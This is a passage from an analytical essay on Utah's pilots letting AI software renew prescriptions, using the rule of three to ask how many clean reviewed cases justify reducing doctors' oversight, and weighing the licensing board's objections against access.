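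Few results are public. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents about three months after Doctronic's launch. The company's analyses rated the risk to patients as minor to moderate at most in cases where the software and the doctors disagreed. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the state thought existing safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. At that point, a doctor still had to approve every renewal, and the state had no robust evidence of benefit.

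In later figures from *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026), doctors agreed with 91 percent of the software's recommendations at first and 97 percent after a second review. Among 250 patients, these rates would leave about 22 disagreements at first and seven or eight after the second review. Some disagreements may be harmless differences of opinion, but one could be a dangerous mistake, so the agreement rate is weak evidence of safety unless someone also counts serious errors. Doctronic's contract lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no pass mark.

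The contract also changes who answers for a renewal. Utah's licensing division promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the AI handled, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to the doctor, who could otherwise become Elish's crumple zone, but it means the prescription may name a doctor whom the division won't hold responsible for it.

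Patients can still sue Doctronic, but its terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May, the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). Nolla's contract forbids such disclaimers from the start (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

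### What a run of clean cases can prove

Suppose doctors review n cases and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that would produce a clean run only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and p is the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate. The table applies the rule to the points where the two Utah pilots reduce review, assuming one prescription per patient.

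| Clean cases | Upper bound on the rate of serious errors | What changes at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Nolla's doctors stop approving prescriptions in advance |
| 250 | 1.2% | Doctronic's doctors stop approving renewals in advance |
| 500 | 0.6% | Nolla's doctors start checking only a sample |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Doctronic's doctors start checking only a sample |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Neither pilot reviews this many patients in full |

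The true rate may be much lower than this upper bound. But a system that makes a serious error in one in 50 patients has a 13 percent chance of getting through its first 100 patients without one. A single serious error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000.

Whether an error rate of 0.6 percent is good enough depends on the drug. It may be acceptable for an acne cream, where even the worst likely error is seldom dangerous. For a blood thinner used to prevent strokes, it could mean that six in every 1,000 patients have a serious bleed or a stroke.

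These figures also describe the average patient in the sample. Doctronic's first 250 patients could choose from about 190 drugs, and most of them probably took the most common ones. If only ten took blood thinners, ten renewals without a mistake would leave an upper bound of 26 percent on the error rate for that group. A long record with blood-pressure tablets can't make up for so few cases, because the mistakes that matter with blood thinners are different.

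The inference also fails if the patients change. The first people to try an AI prescriber may be young, healthy and comfortable with technology, and later ones may be older and take eight drugs. The state acknowledges in its memorandum that it doesn't know how users select themselves. In the eye-screening example, 1.6 percent of the people the software cleared had the disease. If 300 of the 1,000 patients had it instead of 100, the figure would be almost 6 percent, even if the software's accuracy stayed the same.

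Updating the model raises a similar problem, because the 500 clean cases came from the old version. An update that improves the model's conversations with patients could also make it miss a drug interaction it used to catch. A company can rerun old cases through the new version and compare the decisions, which takes much less work than starting again. But that test can't show how patients will respond to the new version's questions, so some new cases still need full review.

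### Errors the reviewers miss

The calculation assumes that the reviewing doctors notice every serious error. If they catch only a share c of them, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(c × n)

If doctors catch 60 percent of the software's errors, 500 clean cases show only that its error rate is below 1 percent, and showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 5,000 clean cases. The experiments on automation bias give little reason to assume that c, the share of errors doctors catch, is close to 1, particularly when doctors see the software's recommendation before deciding for themselves. A pilot could measure c by adding some deliberately wrong renewals to the doctors' queue and blocking them before they reach a pharmacy.

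Some errors are nearly impossible to catch at this stage. Doctronic checks a database that lists the drugs a patient has collected, but not her latest kidney test, a new diagnosis or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. If the patient doesn't mention these things, a reviewer who works from the same information will probably approve Doctronic's mistake, and the case would count as error-free because the two agreed.

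The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record or arrange a free video appointment. It decided instead that the company should recommend these options and record why patients decline them. A requirement would have excluded many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The choice is reasonable for most of the drugs on the list, but the evidence from patients who decline will be weaker. Following up a random sample of them after three months, with blood tests where needed, would reveal errors that no reviewer could have seen at the time.

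### The FDA's approach to drug development

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on using AI output as evidence for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It doesn't cover drug discovery. A company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's exact role in answering it, which the FDA calls the context of use. It then assesses the risk based on how much the model influences the decision compared with other evidence, and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the more evidence the company needs that the model is credible for that role.

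One of the FDA's examples is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in a clinic for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home. The risk of relying on the model is high because its output alone determines who leaves, which gives it a strong influence, and because a mistake could mean that someone has the reaction at home, far from help.

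Strong evidence might mean showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people sent home would have the reaction. By the rule of three, the company would need to observe about 3,000 people whom the model called low-risk and find no reactions among them. If the model puts 70 percent of participants in that group, the company would have to observe almost 4,300 people in total, which is more than many drug trials enrol. It would need much less evidence if it gave the model less influence, for instance by keeping everyone in the clinic and using the model only to decide who gets extra blood tests.

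In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten joint principles for AI in drug development. They include a risk-based approach, a clear context of use and continued management of a model after its introduction. The principles are broad and don't set an acceptable error rate.

Neither document governs Utah's pilots, but the two factors reveal a weakness in them. When a doctor stops approving renewals, the software's influence rises for every drug, although the consequences of an error differ widely between drugs. It would be better to move each group of drugs to lighter review separately. Utah's May memorandum partly does this by proposing to take flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, off the list and to ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding, recent cognitive decline and planned operations before each refill. Any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor.

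### The objections and the case for access

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for Doctronic's pilot to be suspended immediately. They had learned about it only after it went live. They argue that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, because a patient may have developed side effects or may need a different dose. Patients who keep renewing without that judgement could stay on outdated treatment for years.

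The state rejected the demand for immediate suspension the next day, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026)). That was a good reason not to suspend immediately, but it didn't address the board's underlying objection, which will matter most once doctors stop approving each renewal.

Some doctors want a permanent ban on AI replacing physicians in prescribing or managing care. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution submitted to a section of the American Medical Association, calls for model laws to that effect. The AMA's existing policy, which the resolution quotes, is more flexible. It calls for a qualified human in the loop "with few exceptions" and says that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for failures. The eye-screening system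 seems a good candidate for such an exception.

The state's main reply to the doctors is that ordinary refills often fall short of the board's standard. Doctors commonly approve them from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and pharmacists in most states can supply an emergency refill when they can't reach the prescriber. The comparison is partly fair, but as the state concedes, a pharmacist can talk to the patient in person and may know her history, and missing information matters most in long-term illness.

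Supporters also point to the harm to patients who don't get their medicine. The memorandum cites an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to not taking drugs as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare, in *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that friction in getting a prescription accounts for about 30 percent of the problem. His figure includes patients who can't afford the drug, and a quicker renewal won't help them. The 125,000 figure therefore shows that the problem is serious but is a poor guide to how many lives an AI prescriber could save.

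The need for better access doesn't automatically justify removing the doctor's review. Patients told the state they liked Doctronic's round-the-clock service and range of languages when a doctor was still approving every renewal. If each approval takes two minutes, 100,000 renewals a year would require about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time doctors, which Utah could probably manage. Scarcity is a much stronger reason to reduce review in a region with a handful of eye specialists and a million people with diabetes, where specialists couldn't read every eye photograph.

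Suppose that requiring a doctor's approval delays treatment so much that 5 percent of patients go without their tablets, and 4 percent of those patients come to serious harm. The delay then seriously harms 2 patients in every 1,000. Dropping the requirement would do more good than harm if doctors were preventing fewer than 2 equally serious errors per 1,000 patients. By the rule of three, it would take about 1,500 cases without such an error to establish that the software's own rate is that low. People on both sides could agree to this test, but someone would have to measure the delay as well as the errors.

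### Safety cases and the return to closer review

In aviation and nuclear power, engineers write a safety case before a system goes into service. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Liu and Liu borrow the idea for their "autonomy safety case", a document that covers local evidence and remaining risks. They regard greater autonomy as optional, so a hospital that can't make the case can keep requiring a doctor's approval.

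A company that wants to reduce human review of its automated service for renewing blood-pressure tablets might claim that the current version makes serious errors in fewer than 1 in 1,000 renewals. The evidence could include 3,000 reviewed renewals with no serious errors, a test of how many planted errors the reviewers caught, and separate results for patients over 75 and those with kidney disease. One remaining risk would be that a patient doesn't mention a new diagnosis. Writing down the claim, the evidence required and the remaining risks before the pilot starts makes it harder for the company to lower its standards once it has paying customers.

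The table suggests how the renewal service might apply Liu and Liu's rule for reducing or suspending a system's authority.

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The patient reports a new symptom, or her records conflict | Withhold the renewal and send the case to a doctor |
| The company changes the model | Return to approval in advance until enough new cases are clean |
| The company adds a new group of drugs | Require approval in advance for that group |
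| Reviewers fall behind with their samples | Return to approval in advance until they catch up |
| A renewal causes serious harm | Suspend renewals of that drug while someone investigates |

Utah's pilots already place some limits on automation. In the pilot for psychiatric drugs, the chatbot must send a case to a human if there are signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or worsening symptoms, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. The state can also modify or cancel Doctronic's pilot if it misses safety benchmarks, although the state would find it easier to know when to do so if the contract set pass marks.

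Doctors who check only a sample of cases may notice a decline too late. Suppose Doctronic handles 1,000 renewals a month and doctors check 5 percent of them. If an update raises the rate of serious errors to 2 percent, about 20 patients a month are affected, but there is a 36 percent chance that a sample of 50 includes none of them. At 20,000 renewals a month, the same 5 percent would be 1,000 cases, which would almost certainly reveal the problem. A small service therefore needs to check a minimum number of cases, and it should check more of them after an update and for the riskiest drugs.

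The service also needs to keep enough doctors to resume approving every renewal. A company that has dismissed most of its reviewers can't do this at short notice, and would have to choose between unchecked renewals and patients without their tablets. The service's safety case should name the doctors who would take over and state how many renewals they could handle in a day.
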